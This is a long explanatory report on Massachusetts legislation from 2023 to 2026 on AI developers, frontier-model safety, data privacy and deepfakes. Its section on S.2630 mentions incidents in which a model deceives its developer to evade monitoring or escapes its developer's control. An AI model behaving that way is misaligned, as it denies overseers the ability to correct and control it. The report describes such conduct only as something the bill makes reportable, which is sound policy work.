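# AI, deepfake and data privacy bills in the Massachusetts legislature, 2023 to 2026

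## The 2023 bill drafted with ChatGPT, and how a Massachusetts bill becomes law

The Massachusetts legislature, formally called the General Court, has worked on bills about artificial intelligence, data privacy and deepfakes since January 2023. Deepfakes are images, video or sound made or altered by computer so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. In 2024 the legislature enacted a law on intimate images that covers deepfakes. Both chambers have passed a data privacy act, but in different versions. Broader bills to regulate the companies that build or run AI systems have not passed.

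Barry Finegold, a Democratic state senator from Andover, filed an early bill of this broad kind, S.31, on January 20, 2023. It dealt with generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two months earlier. Axios' *Massachusetts could rein in ChatGPT* (2023) explained that it was a free website where people typed questions or instructions and got back conversation, term papers or sonnets. Finegold's staff used ChatGPT to write part of the bill and said so in its title, which begins *An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT* (2023).

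### From petition to law

The General Court has a House of 160 members and a Senate of 40, and sits in two-year sessions. S.31 belonged to the 193rd, which covered 2023 and 2024.

A bill starts as a petition that a legislator files in either chamber. The clerk gives it a number and refers it to a committee, usually a joint committee of senators and representatives who specialize in its subject. S.31 went to the Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity. Joint committees must hold a public hearing on every bill they receive, so a hearing is weak evidence that a bill will pass.

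According to the Massachusetts Bar Association's *Filing a bill*, a committee can recommend that a bill pass (as filed, with amendments or in a new draft), recommend that it fail, or send it to study. A new draft is a rewritten bill with its own number, which the committee reports in place of one or more earlier bills. The association says a study order is most often "a quiet way to kill a bill". Under the *Joint Rules of the Senate and House of Representatives* (2025), the chair must report any bill still undecided at the committee's deadline with a recommendation to study it, so a bill can stop there without any legislator voting against it.

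A favorable report counts as the first of three readings, and the bill then usually goes to another committee. For many bills this is the chamber's Ways and Means committee, and many of them go no further. The Senate clerk's guide, *How an Idea Becomes a Law*, describes the next steps: a second reading with debate and amendments, a legal check by the Committee on Bills in the Third Reading, and a third reading. The chamber then votes on whether to engross the bill, which means to pass it and send it to the other chamber. The second chamber takes the bill through its own readings. If the two chambers pass different texts and neither gives way, they appoint a conference committee of three senators and three representatives to negotiate a single text, which each chamber must accept or reject whole.

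After both chambers vote to enact, the governor can sign the bill, let it become law unsigned, veto it or return it with proposed amendments. A two-thirds vote in each chamber overrides a veto.

### The July 31 deadline

Bills can also fail because time runs out. A 1995 joint rule ended formal business in the second year of a session on July 31. The chambers kept meeting in informal sessions after that date, but according to the Massachusetts Legislature's glossary, those are for non-controversial matters, while debates and roll-call votes take place in formal sessions. A contested bill therefore had to clear its conference committee and both chambers by the end of July. In 2022 and 2024 the last sitting ran past sunrise on August 1, and in 2024 lawmakers bent the rules to finish several major bills later, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *House counteroffer to primary care may focus on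 prescription drugs*.

On June 26, 2025, the two chambers amended the rule. They may now hold formal sessions after July 31 to take up reports from conference committees formed by that date, late spending bills, vetoes, and bills the governor has returned with amendments. A reporter quoted in NEPM's *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (2026) said that whatever both chambers have passed and sent into negotiation by July 31 can still be finished before the session ends. The extension does not cover a bill that is still in Ways and Means or that only one chamber has passed.

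Other joint rules changed the same day. Senators on a joint committee now vote only on Senate bills and representatives only on House bills, with a few exceptions, so that neither chamber can hold up the other's bills. According to the legislature's fact sheet, *Joint Rules Agreement of the 194th General Court of Massachusetts*, each conference committee must also hold its first meeting in public, and at least 24 hours must pass between the committee's report and a vote.

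The first test of the new calendar has gone poorly. In November 2026, House Majority Leader Michael Moran did not expect the legislature to finish all 13 outstanding bills (Lisinski, 2026, *Lower your expectations*). Any bill that does not reach the governor's desk by January 5, 2027 expires. Senate President Karen Spilka was already considering a return to the old deadline (Lisinski, 2026, *Frustrated by 'prolonged inaction,' Spilka might backtrack on extending legislative deadline*). With four weeks left, lawmakers still could not say whether every unfinished proposal would pass (Lisinski, 2026, *Amid legislative freeze, annual spending bill is already one of the latest*). The rule matters here because the data privacy act went to a conference committee that includes Finegold.

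### Drafting with a chatbot

Finegold wanted to show what ChatGPT could do and use the demonstration to argue that it needed rules. In an interview with the news site MassLive, republished by Governing as *Massachusetts Lawmaker Uses ChatGPT to Draft Bill Limiting Its Use*, he said that government had failed to provide "proper guardrails" for Facebook and that he hoped to act sooner this time. He thought clear rules would help technology companies too.

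ChatGPT sometimes refused to draft a bill or stopped halfway through an answer. It also repeated the staff's prompts back to them and had incomplete knowledge of the format of the Massachusetts General Laws, according to Governing's *Lawmakers Experiment With ChatGPT to Write Bills*. Finegold estimated that it got his office "70 percent" of what it needed. His office credited it with defining a key term, expanding the list of operating standards and clarifying the registration process. The bill defines only two terms, "large-scale generative artificial intelligence model" and "parameter", so ChatGPT presumably wrote one of those definitions.

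The main policy ideas came from people. Finegold told WBZ NewsRadio that his office had to add the attorney general's role, the risk assessments and the plagiarism provisions. The 70 percent is therefore better read as a share of the drafting than of the thinking, and it is only a sponsor's impression. Representative Josh Cutler also filed a bill that month, on AI in mental health services, which he said ChatGPT had generated from a very brief query.

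S.31 ends with a disclaimer that readers should attribute any errors to the bill's "human authors" and not to the language model. Finegold's office told Axios that ChatGPT added this without being prompted. The disclaimer creates no legal duty or defense, but it is right that people are responsible for the errors, since the senator who files a bill answers for its text whatever tool produced it.

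### What S.31 would have required

The bill would have added a short chapter, 93A½, to the General Laws. It covered any company "operating" a model with at least one billion parameters that generates "text or other forms of output".

Engineers use "parameters" to mean the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. The bill defines the term much more broadly, as "any variable or value used to control the operation or output" of a model. That wording also covers settings that a user picks, such as how long or how random an answer should be. A few settings make no difference to a count of a billion, but a model also computes many intermediate values while it works out an answer, and these arguably control the output too. If they count, the law could cover a model when it handles a long document but not when it handles a short one.

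The threshold was also too low. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, already had 1.5 billion parameters. The bill's text sets no minimum for revenue, users or spending, although press accounts described it as aimed at the biggest AI companies. A small firm that ran a freely downloadable model on its own servers would have been "operating" it. Read literally, the bill would also have applied to a retailer whose billion-parameter system only recommended products.

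The bill required every covered company to meet six operating standards. The one on discrimination provides that the model "shall not be used to engage in discrimination or bias" on the basis of legally protected characteristics, but it doesn't specify whose use it covers. If an employer asks a chatbot to weed out older applicants, the employer discriminates, but the duty falls on the company that runs the chatbot. The bill contains no defense for a company that took reasonable steps to prevent this, and it doesn't define "bias". Andrew Sellars, a law professor at Boston University, told Li in *State Senator drafts legislation to regulate tools like ChatGPT* that the provisions on discrimination and plagiarism both needed more definition.

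Finegold cared most about the plagiarism standard. He called a watermark "the most important thing" and believed that New York City's schools would not have banned ChatGPT if its text had carried one. A text watermark is a statistical pattern created by making the model slightly more likely to use words selected by a secret key. A detector with the key checks a passage for that pattern, which paraphrasing weakens by replacing the words. Sellars saw no technical solution for what the bill proposed, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned the committee that other tools would easily get around a watermark.

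Recent research mostly supports them. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026) tested several watermarks on diffusion language models, which need not write words from left to right. After a second model paraphrased the watermarked answers, detectors set to wrongly flag 1% of unwatermarked texts caught between 2.2% and 8.5% of the paraphrased answers. Other methods survive paraphrasing better. In *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026), detection still scored about 0.80 to 0.87 after three rounds of paraphrasing, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But that scale measures how well a detector ranks texts overall, and a school that accuses students needs very few false alarms. In the diffusion study, the better watermarks still scored 0.67 to 0.75 even though the detectors missed nearly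 all of the paraphrased answers at the 1% setting.

S.31 allowed a company to offer "an authentication process" instead of a watermark, so that users could find out whether its model had produced a given output. A searchable log of past answers might have been enough. A log would be easier to build than a durable watermark, but it would miss copies that had been rewritten, and a teacher would have to query each company's service in turn. Allowing this alternative made the rule possible to meet, despite objections that it wasn't, but gave up most of what Finegold wanted from it.

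Three standards on personal data would have required companies to protect the data of people whose information trained the model, to delete or de-identify data they no longer needed, and to obtain "informed consent from individuals before collecting, using or disclosing their data". The consent rule is the hardest provision in the bill to apply, because developers train language models on text from across the web, written by or about millions of people they cannot identify and so cannot ask. The bill does not define "data" and makes no exception for published material, so enforcing it as written would have ruled out the usual way of building these models. Sellars pointed out that federal anti-hacking law seemed largely to permit web scraping, so the bill would have been a sharp departure.

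The rule was also too broad in another way, as CCIA (2023), the same trade group, argued in its written comments. The consent requirement was not limited to data used for the AI model, so a company that ran a chatbot and an email service would have needed informed consent to handle email data too, even to filter spam. CCIA has an obvious interest in weaker rules, but it read the text correctly on this point. Its proposed fix, limiting the clause to data used for the model, would have been a small edit, though it would not have solved the problem of web text.

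The remaining standard calls for "regular risk assessments" to identify and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks. The bill sets no schedule for the assessments and does not require a company to show anyone the results.

Registration would not have required companies to disclose their risk assessments either. They would have had to give the attorney general their contact details, an explanation of how they collect, store and secure data, and a description of the model, including its capacity, training data, intended use and design process. The deadline was 90 days after the act took effect, which works for companies already in business but sets no clear date for one that launches a model later. Companies had no duty to update their entries. The attorney general would have had to keep a public registry of the registered companies, but the bill does not specify whether it would include the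 descriptions of their models or only their names, which would have mattered to companies with trade secrets.

### Who could sue

S.31 relied for enforcement on Section 4 of Chapter 93A, the state's consumer protection law, which lets the attorney general sue over unfair or deceptive practices. A court can order the company to stop and to give back what customers lost. If the company knew or should have known it was breaking the law, the court can add a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, plus the state's costs. Each violation of the court's order carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The attorney general must normally give the company five days' notice and a chance to talk before suing. The "should have known" test would have softened the discrimination standard somewhat, because a company with no reason to suspect a user's misuse would face an order to stop but probably no penalty.

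CCIA complained that S.31 said only that the attorney general may "bring an action", without naming the relief. This objection is weak, since the same sentence of the bill refers to section 4 of Chapter 93A, which spells out the relief. A narrower gap is that section 4 deals with practices that another part of Chapter 93A makes unlawful, and S.31 never states that breaking its own rules counts as such a practice. But the state's data-breach statute, *Mass. Gen. Laws ch. 93H § 6* (2007), has almost the same enforcement sentence, so S.31 followed an established pattern.

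CCIA made a stronger point when it objected that the bill left nearly all the detail to regulations that the attorney general would write. Those regulations could have fixed the problems with the parameter count, the timing of risk assessments and late registrations, but they probably could not have rewritten the consent rule.

S.31 gave individuals no private right of action, meaning they could not sue over violations themselves. Finegold's office did not use section 9 of *Chapter 93A*, which provides for civil actions and class actions by private parties. Massachusetts added private remedies to that law because the state could not handle all the complaints, which is still the usual argument for them. Companies tend to fight such remedies because they expose them to suits from every potential plaintiff instead of one public office with limited staff. Under S.31, a person whose data a company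 had used without consent could have complained to the attorney general and waited for the office to act. A private suit under section 9 would have had to show that the company's conduct was unfair or deceptive in its own right.

### The hearing and the new draft

Finegold's bill, S.31, stood out among state proposals in early 2023 because it placed duties directly on companies. By late March, lawmakers in at least 28 states had introduced AI measures, most of which would have set up a task force, a commission or an agency (LexisNexis, 2023). The bill's one co-sponsor, Senator Adam Gomez, signed on three days before the hearing.

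The Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity held the hearing on July 13, 2023. Its official record lists 40 bills, on subjects from cable contracts to blockchain, and a running time of three hours and 21 minutes, or about five minutes per bill. The State House News Service report published in Banker & Tradesman suggests that S.31 was not the main focus. Witnesses from the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Massachusetts ACLU supported a different proposal, a commission to catalog the automated decision systems (software that aids or replaces human decisions) that state government uses. Kade Crockford of the ACLU noted that the committee was considering such a bill for the third session in a row. Representative Tricia Farley-Bouvier, the committee's co-chair, worried about parole decisions that rely on historical data and repeat past discrimination.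 The report cited Finegold's comments on his own bill from February, when he had said that government should "play referee" so that all companies would know the rules.

Finegold sounded unsure that a state should regulate AI. He told Garrity and Kashinsky (2023), in *ChatGPT enters legislative chat*, an issue of Politico's Massachusetts newsletter, that the federal government had a responsibility to set the guardrails, and that a patchwork of state laws could make systems like ChatGPT "almost impossible to regulate". The two reporters saw no rush in the state government to regulate AI, and found outside advocates more interested in data privacy. They had also given S.31 to ChatGPT and asked for arguments on both sides. It cited protecting privacy and preventing bias in favor, and bureaucratic burdens and the risk of outdated rules against. Finegold thought it had done "a pretty good job".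 Its arguments did not address the drafting problems that CCIA and Sellars had found in the bill's clauses.

On December 28, 2023, some weeks before its deadline, the committee folded S.31 into a new draft, S.2539, instead of sending it to study. LegiScan's *Bill Text* page lists S.31 as dead from that date, and neither chamber voted on it.

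## Later bills on AI developers, discrimination and employment, and why they stalled

S.2539, *An Act relative to cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2023), replaced S.31 in December 2023. The new draft combined 13 petitions into 45 pages, mostly about cybersecurity. It covered data breaches, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loans to replace outdated state computer systems, and a ban on armed robots. What remained of Finegold's bill was in the roughly eight pages that set up an Automated Decision Making Control Board.

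### What S.2539 kept from S.31

S.2539 kept S.31's three standards on personal data (security, consent and deletion) but left the board to turn them into regulations. The board would also have defined "informed consent", and it could have used that definition to exempt text already published on the web, which might have solved the worst problem in S.31. But companies would not have known their duties until the 21-member board had settled them.

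The committee dropped the watermark and the public registry and changed who was covered. S.31 applied to companies that operated large generative models, while S.2539 applied to public bodies and to any "entity within the commonwealth" that used an automated decision system. S.2539 might not have covered a company that only built models in California.

The bill counted decision software as an automated decision system if it used algorithms or AI, and it defined an algorithm as little more than a set of rules for solving a problem. This would have covered a spreadsheet that a bakery used to decide how much flour to order. The board was meant to study systems that may affect human welfare, but the bill did not limit the board's rulemaking power to those systems.

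### Algorithmic discrimination and employment

S.2539 gave the board detailed powers, mostly over government, whereas S.31 had dealt with discrimination in a single sentence. The board could have barred state, county and municipal agencies from using automated systems in certain areas. Before buying a system, agencies would have had to check whether it was likely to affect a group disproportionately or unfairly. They would also have had to explain decisions to the people affected and respond when a system caused harm.

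The bill's list of protected characteristics was unusually long, including economic status, receipt of public assistance and location of residence as well as race, sex and disability. Some programs are supposed to treat people differently on these grounds. For example, software that checks eligibility for food aid must favor people with low incomes. The bill did not distinguish this kind of different treatment from the unjust kind, so the board would have had to decide which was which.

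The board could set standards for private companies to promote fairness, accountability and transparency, but the specific duties applied only to government. A person turned down by a city's hiring software could have asked for an explanation, but a person turned down by the same software at a private firm would have had that right only if the board added it. The board or the attorney general could collect fines of up to $1,000 a day for violations. Individuals could sue under the section on armed robots but not under the one on automated decisions.

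Other bills dealt with employers directly. H.1873, a 2023 bill titled *An Act preventing a dystopian work environment*, would have required employers to notify workers before using an automated decision system on them, correct decisions based on inaccurate data, and give the state a yearly list of the systems they used. The FAIR (Fostering Artificial Intelligence Responsibility) Act, filed in 2025 as S.35 and H.77, would restrict electronic monitoring at work and the use of automated tools in decisions such as hiring and firing. H.97, from the same year, is broader. Much like Colorado's 2024 AI law, it would place duties on companies that develop or use "high-risk" systems, meaning those that help decide matters such as jobs, loans or housing. None of these bills has become law.

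S.2539 went to Senate Ways and Means on the day the committee reported it and was still there when the session ended a year later. Two of Senator Michael Moore's petitions had gone into the bill, and he refiled it in January 2025 as S.49, *An Act relative to cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2025), with the same board and powers. Moore's summary on the Massachusetts Legislature's website calls the board a "commission", which understates its power to write binding rules and collect fines. By March 2026, S.49 was also in Senate Ways and Means.

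### S.37 and California's vetoed bill

Finegold changed direction with S.37, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), which dealt with disasters that the most powerful models might cause and did not cover ordinary chatbots or hiring software. It closely followed SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in September 2024.

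Both bills covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely, which Finegold's summary of the bill called a "killswitch". The bills would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. An outside investigator would have checked compliance every year. Data centers would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model.

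Finegold's bill, S.37, halved the maximum penalties in California's SB 1047. The maximum for a first violation fell from 10% to 5% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and the maximum for later violations fell from 30% to 15%. S.37 also made the state's technology secretary responsible for updating the computing threshold, which SB 1047 would have left to a new board.

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 applies equally to S.37. He argued that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of using size to measure risk, but it does not show that the largest models need no rules. S.37 would at least have let the secretary revise the threshold every year based on which models seemed likely to cause serious harm.

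### S.2630 and California's enacted law

The technology committee scheduled its hearing on S.37 for September 11, 2025, according to the Massachusetts Legislature. On September 29, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder California law that relies on disclosure. Nine days later the Massachusetts committee filed a redraft, S.2630 (2025), which used SB 53's title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and most of its text. The redraft changed Finegold's bill substantially:

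| | S.37 (January 2025) | S.2630 (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Power to stop a release | Release banned if the risk is unreasonable | None |
| Outside review | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
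| Maximum penalty | 5% of training compute cost, then 15% | $1 million per violation |

The heaviest duties in S.2630 apply only to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a frontier model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each company must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework yearly and explain any material change within 30 days.

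The framework deals with "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The bill does not count a fall in share prices as damage, or harm from information that was already public in much the same form.

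This definition leaves out discrimination, plagiarism and the misuse of personal data, the main subjects of S.31. It also excludes many harms that happen to one person at a time. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people in separate conversations, the total harm could be very large without any single incident reaching the threshold.

Developers must tell the attorney general about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. These include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. California's law has the same deadlines, but the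 15-day reports go to the state's emergency services office.

S.2630 gives large developers a reason to promise little, because they can be fined for breaking their own frameworks and the bill sets no minimum standard for any of the subjects it lists for a framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic information about their models, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. However, S.2630 allows penalties for a missing document or a late report, while S.37 allowed them against developers mainly when a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

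The committee also adapted California's text carelessly. S.2630 lets employees report dangers through "the hotline described in this section", but the section describes no hotline. California's law refers to one that another statute had already set up. The bill also requires the attorney general to consult "MassCompute", a proposed public computing cluster that the state has not built or funded, before recommending new thresholds.

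### How far apart the thresholds are

A common approximation for the computing needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × training tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, this gives:

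6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 operations

S.31, with its threshold of one billion parameters, would have covered this model. S.2630's threshold of 10^26 operations is some 800,000 times the computation used to train it. A developer could reach that threshold by training a model with one trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens. The new threshold excluded the small firms and retailers that S.31 might have covered by accident, and left a few very large companies.

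### The 2026 economic development bill

S.2630 went to Senate Ways and Means on October 16, 2025, and the Massachusetts Legislature's history of the bill showed no further action by March 2026. A House amendment, *Amendment #166 to H5562*, later proposed adding a frontier AI chapter with the same title as S.2630's to an economic development bill. Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, July 6-10* (2026) put the cost of that bill, H.5562, at $561 million. The House passed it by 148 votes to 2, but the version sent to the Senate, renumbered H.5576, had no frontier AI provisions.

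Senate Ways and Means reported its own version on July 16, 2026, which did include a frontier AI chapter. Senator Michael Rush then offered an amendment that made the chapter much stricter than S.2630 (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026). It required large developers to publish a report on the catastrophic risks of their models at least every 180 days and to hire an auditor every year to check their compliance with the chapter's other disclosure rules. Independent evaluators would also test the models for catastrophic risk at least every 120 days and publish their findings, with redactions allowed for trade secrets and security.

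The two schedules do not fit together well. A developer must hire an evaluator within 30 days of each risk report, but one that reports every 180 days will need another evaluation in between to stay within the 120-day limit, for a total of about four a year. A developer that published its risk reports every 120 days could comply with three.

The amendment set more careful rules for paying the evaluators. It would bar them from depending financially on the developer, but let the developer pay them market rates if the state found no other funding. It would also bar payment that depends on the results and require evaluators to disclose their funding and other recent work for the company. These rules would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because a company could still choose a different evaluator next time. The attorney general would have to publish standards for evaluators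 and could also rate them, which would make it easier to notice a company that kept choosing lenient ones.

The Senate passed its bill just after midnight on July 24 (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). According to Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026), the bill included the 120-day evaluations, a first for a US state, but the state could not use the findings to halt AI development.

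The chambers appointed a conference committee on July 30, one day before the deadline for doing so. Its members include Finegold and the chairs of the two Ways and Means committees, Senator Michael Rodrigues and Representative Aaron Michlewitz. The bill was still in conference on December 3, according to Mendelsohn (2026) in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, a post on the LessWrong forum. Michlewitz said that lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then there, while Rodrigues was optimistic. If the two chambers miss the January deadline, the AI provisions expire with the rest of the bill.

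### Why the bills stalled

The legislature's records show where the earlier bills stopped but not why, so explanations are mostly inference. S.2539, S.49 and S.2630 all went to Senate Ways and Means after a favorable report, so that committee seems to have been the obstacle. It may have hesitated because the bills proposed new boards, funds or a public computing cluster, which would cost money. But it was not opposed to regulating AI developers in general, since it put a frontier AI chapter into the economic development bill in 2026.

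Bundling probably hurt S.2539. Anyone who disliked its cybersecurity code, its breach rules or its ban on armed robots had a reason to oppose the whole bill, and the AI board was a small part of it. In 2026, bundling helped because the AI provisions were in bills with spending that both chambers wanted, but it also tied the provisions to unrelated disputes. The Senate's bill would change a tax rebate law that voters had approved, and the House's would let towns give tenants the first chance to buy their building when the owner sells.

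Industry opposition is easier to document. The trade group CCIA objected to S.31 in 2023. In 2026, OpenAI and Google opposed the Senate's provisions, while AI safety groups and Anthropic, another leading AI developer, supported them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, told Ryan that inconsistent state rules just mean confusion, and that states should follow Illinois, which requires a yearly audit of whether companies keep to their own safety guidelines. Fowler compared the Illinois audit to a car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart.

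OpenAI also warned that the evaluations would slow the release of models that could help defend against cyberattacks. Rush's amendment does not require a company to wait for an evaluator before releasing a model, so any delay would have to come from the staff time spent on evaluations. The complaint about inconsistency is stronger, because a company would need separate reviews for Massachusetts. OpenAI's objections to frequent evaluations cannot explain why S.2630 spent months in committee, since that bill did not require any. Anthropic's support makes it harder to claim that the rules are unworkable for a leading developer.

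The state's wish to attract AI companies may have mattered too. Governor Maura Healey, a Democrat, announced plans in 2024 to make Massachusetts a hub for AI development (Adame 2026, *AI experts say Healey's order restricting data center construction in Mass*). She left AI safeguards out of the original economic development proposal, though that alone does not show she objected to them. Finegold rejected the idea that the state had to choose between attracting AI companies and adopting safeguards. "We can do both", he said in a statement on the Senate bill, published on Senator Will Brownsberger's website (*Economic Development Bill*). California lends his view some support, since it is home to most of the leading US developers and still enacted SB 53.

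By September 2026, Healey was publicly saying that the federal government should regulate AI "before it's too late", according to NewBostonPost's *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails 'Before It's Too Late'* (2026). That month, US Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. This draft came too late to explain the failure of S.2539, though legislators could reasonably question passing rules that Congress might soon cancel. The wider prospect of federal action did not stop California, New York and Illinois, which have all enacted laws on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

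The best-supported explanation for why the 2026 provisions stalled is that the chambers disagreed. The Senate voted for them, and the House passed its bill without them. House leaders may object to the evaluations, prefer a federal law or be holding out for something else in the package, but these reasons are still guesses.

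## Deepfakes: the 2024 intimate image law and the 2026 election bills

While the broad AI bills stalled, the legislature passed a criminal law, *An Act to Prevent Abuse and Exploitation*, which Governor Healey signed on June 20, 2024. The act covers deepfakes through a single definition, but most of it is unrelated to AI. It bans revenge porn (sharing explicit images without the consent of the person in them), widens the grounds for restraining orders against abusive partners, and changes how courts treat teenagers who exchange nude pictures.

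Massachusetts was the 49th state to prohibit revenge porn, leaving only South Carolina without a ban, according to NBC Boston's *Gov. Healey signs Mass. revenge porn bill into law Thursday*. Advocates for the change told GBH (2024) that the gap in the law came partly from a 2005 ruling by the Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court. The ruling made it difficult to bring charges unless three or more incidents had taken place, so a single upload could go unpunished. An earlier attempt to close the gap failed because the Senate left too little time at the end of a session.

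### What a prosecutor must prove

The act adds an offense to the state's criminal harassment statute, and one incident is enough. A prosecutor must show that the defendant knowingly distributed visual material depicting another person who is nude, partially nude or engaged in sexual conduct. The person must be identifiable from the image or from accompanying information, such as a name in a caption. The distribution must also have caused the person physical or economic injury or substantial emotional distress.

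The prosecutor can prove the defendant's state of mind by showing an intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten, coerce or cause substantial emotional distress. Reckless disregard also suffices if it extends to the likelihood of such harm, the depicted person's lack of consent, and their reasonable expectation that the material would remain private. Agreeing to the making of an image does not count as agreeing to its distribution.

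The offense includes images produced by "digitization", which the act defines as creating or altering visual material so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person" to be authentic. This covers a real face placed on another body and an image generated entirely by software. It may not cover a fake visibly labeled "AI-generated", though such an image can still humiliate the person shown. A prosecutor could argue that the offense applies to visual material in general, "including" digitized material, and that a labeled fake is still a digital image of the victim.

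The recklessness standard is hard to apply to deepfakes, because people can hardly expect an image to remain private if they never knew it existed. Prosecutors will probably have to prove intent to harm in most of these cases, which would make it harder to convict someone who shared a fake for amusement or money.

A first offense carries up to two and a half years in a house of correction (a county jail), a fine of up to $10,000, or both. For a repeat offender, the maximum rises to 10 years in state prison and a $15,000 fine. The law took effect on September 18, 2024, according to a legal update for police, *An Act to Prevent Abuse and Exploitation* (2024).

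### Making an image and removing one

The law punishes people who share these images but not people who only make them. "Distribute" covers any form of transmission, so sending a deepfake to one friend would count. Someone who runs a coworker's photo through an app that removes clothing but never shares the result does not commit this offense. Limiting the crime to sharing keeps the police out of people's private files, but prosecutors can act only after someone has shared the image.

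The act adds "coercive control" by a partner or relative to the grounds for a restraining order. This can include a threat to publish sexually explicit images, so some victims can get help before an image is published.

Websites and telecommunications companies are exempt for content that someone else provided. The act also exempts distribution in the public interest, matters of public concern, and voluntary nudity in commercial settings. A court can still order people to stop distributing an image, but the act does not require platforms to take one down when a victim asks.

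The federal Take It Down Act fills this gap by requiring platforms to remove an intimate image, real or AI-made, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Curi and Deehan (2026) reported in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* that the act took effect in May 2026. They also reported that advocates were already complaining of inconsistent removal processes and expected that strong enforcement would require lawsuits.

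### Minors

The 2024 law treats teenagers more leniently when they break the state's laws on sexual images of children. Before arraignment, the judge must normally pause the case and send the child to an educational program that the attorney general develops. The district attorney can object in writing, and the judge then decides. Minors do not have to register as sex offenders if the juvenile court finds them responsible under the act's new section for minors. They also have a defense if the image shows only themselves, or if someone aged 16 or over willingly made it and gave it to them and they did not pass it on.

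The program must teach "the responsible use of visual material digitization", but the act's automatic referral does not cover every teenager who shares a deepfake. It applies to charges under the child-image laws, not to the new harassment offense. A 15-year-old who shared a real nude photo of a classmate would normally go to the program, while one who shared a fake nude of a teacher would go only if the judge or district attorney referred the case.

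### Known prosecutions

The best-documented deepfake case in Massachusetts is federal. James Florence Jr. of Plymouth pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child pornography, according to the Justice Department. He had been targeting women he knew since at least 2008, and he posted thousands of fake, photoshopped or AI-generated explicit images of them. A judge sentenced him to nine years, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts announced in *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years*. Police arrested him in September 2024, the month the state law took effect, so that law could have applied to little or none of what he did.

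Few state cases have been reported. The Miami Herald described a police investigation in which the person in a seemingly real explicit image showed a detective the unaltered original, and the article cited the new Massachusetts law. The scarcity of reports does not prove that prosecutors rarely use the law. The act requires a yearly report on cases against minors under the child-image laws, but no similar count for adults.

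### What the election bills would do

On February 11, 2026, the House passed two bills on deepfakes in politics, the same day its Ways and Means committee reported them. H.5093, *An Act to protect against election misinformation* (2026), passed 154 to 3, and H.5094, *An Act enhancing disclosure requirements for synthetic media in political advertising* (2026), passed 157 to 0.

H.5093 would prohibit distributing "materially deceptive" audio or visual media within 90 days of an election with candidates on the ballot. The term covers fabricated or intentionally manipulated media about a candidate's appearance, speech or conduct, or about the safety or regular operations of an election. The bill would also ban communications with "verifiably false information" about when and how to vote, the certification of results, or endorsements.

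H.5093 would allow a campaign to use AI in an honest ad, and it would apply to a deceptive clip made with ordinary editing software. Speaker Ron Mariano was therefore wrong to say that the election bills "ban the use of AI in campaign ads 90 days before an election", as quoted in *House Passes Bills Regulating AI Use in Elections* (2026).

To break the ban on deceptive media about candidates, a person would have to act with "actual malice", a libel law term for knowing that something is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. The person would also have to intend either to injure the candidate's reputation or to deceive a voter into voting for or against the candidate. Someone who forwards a fake clip in the honest belief that it is real would not be liable. The intent requirement would exclude very little campaign material, because nearly every attack ad is meant to injure a reputation.

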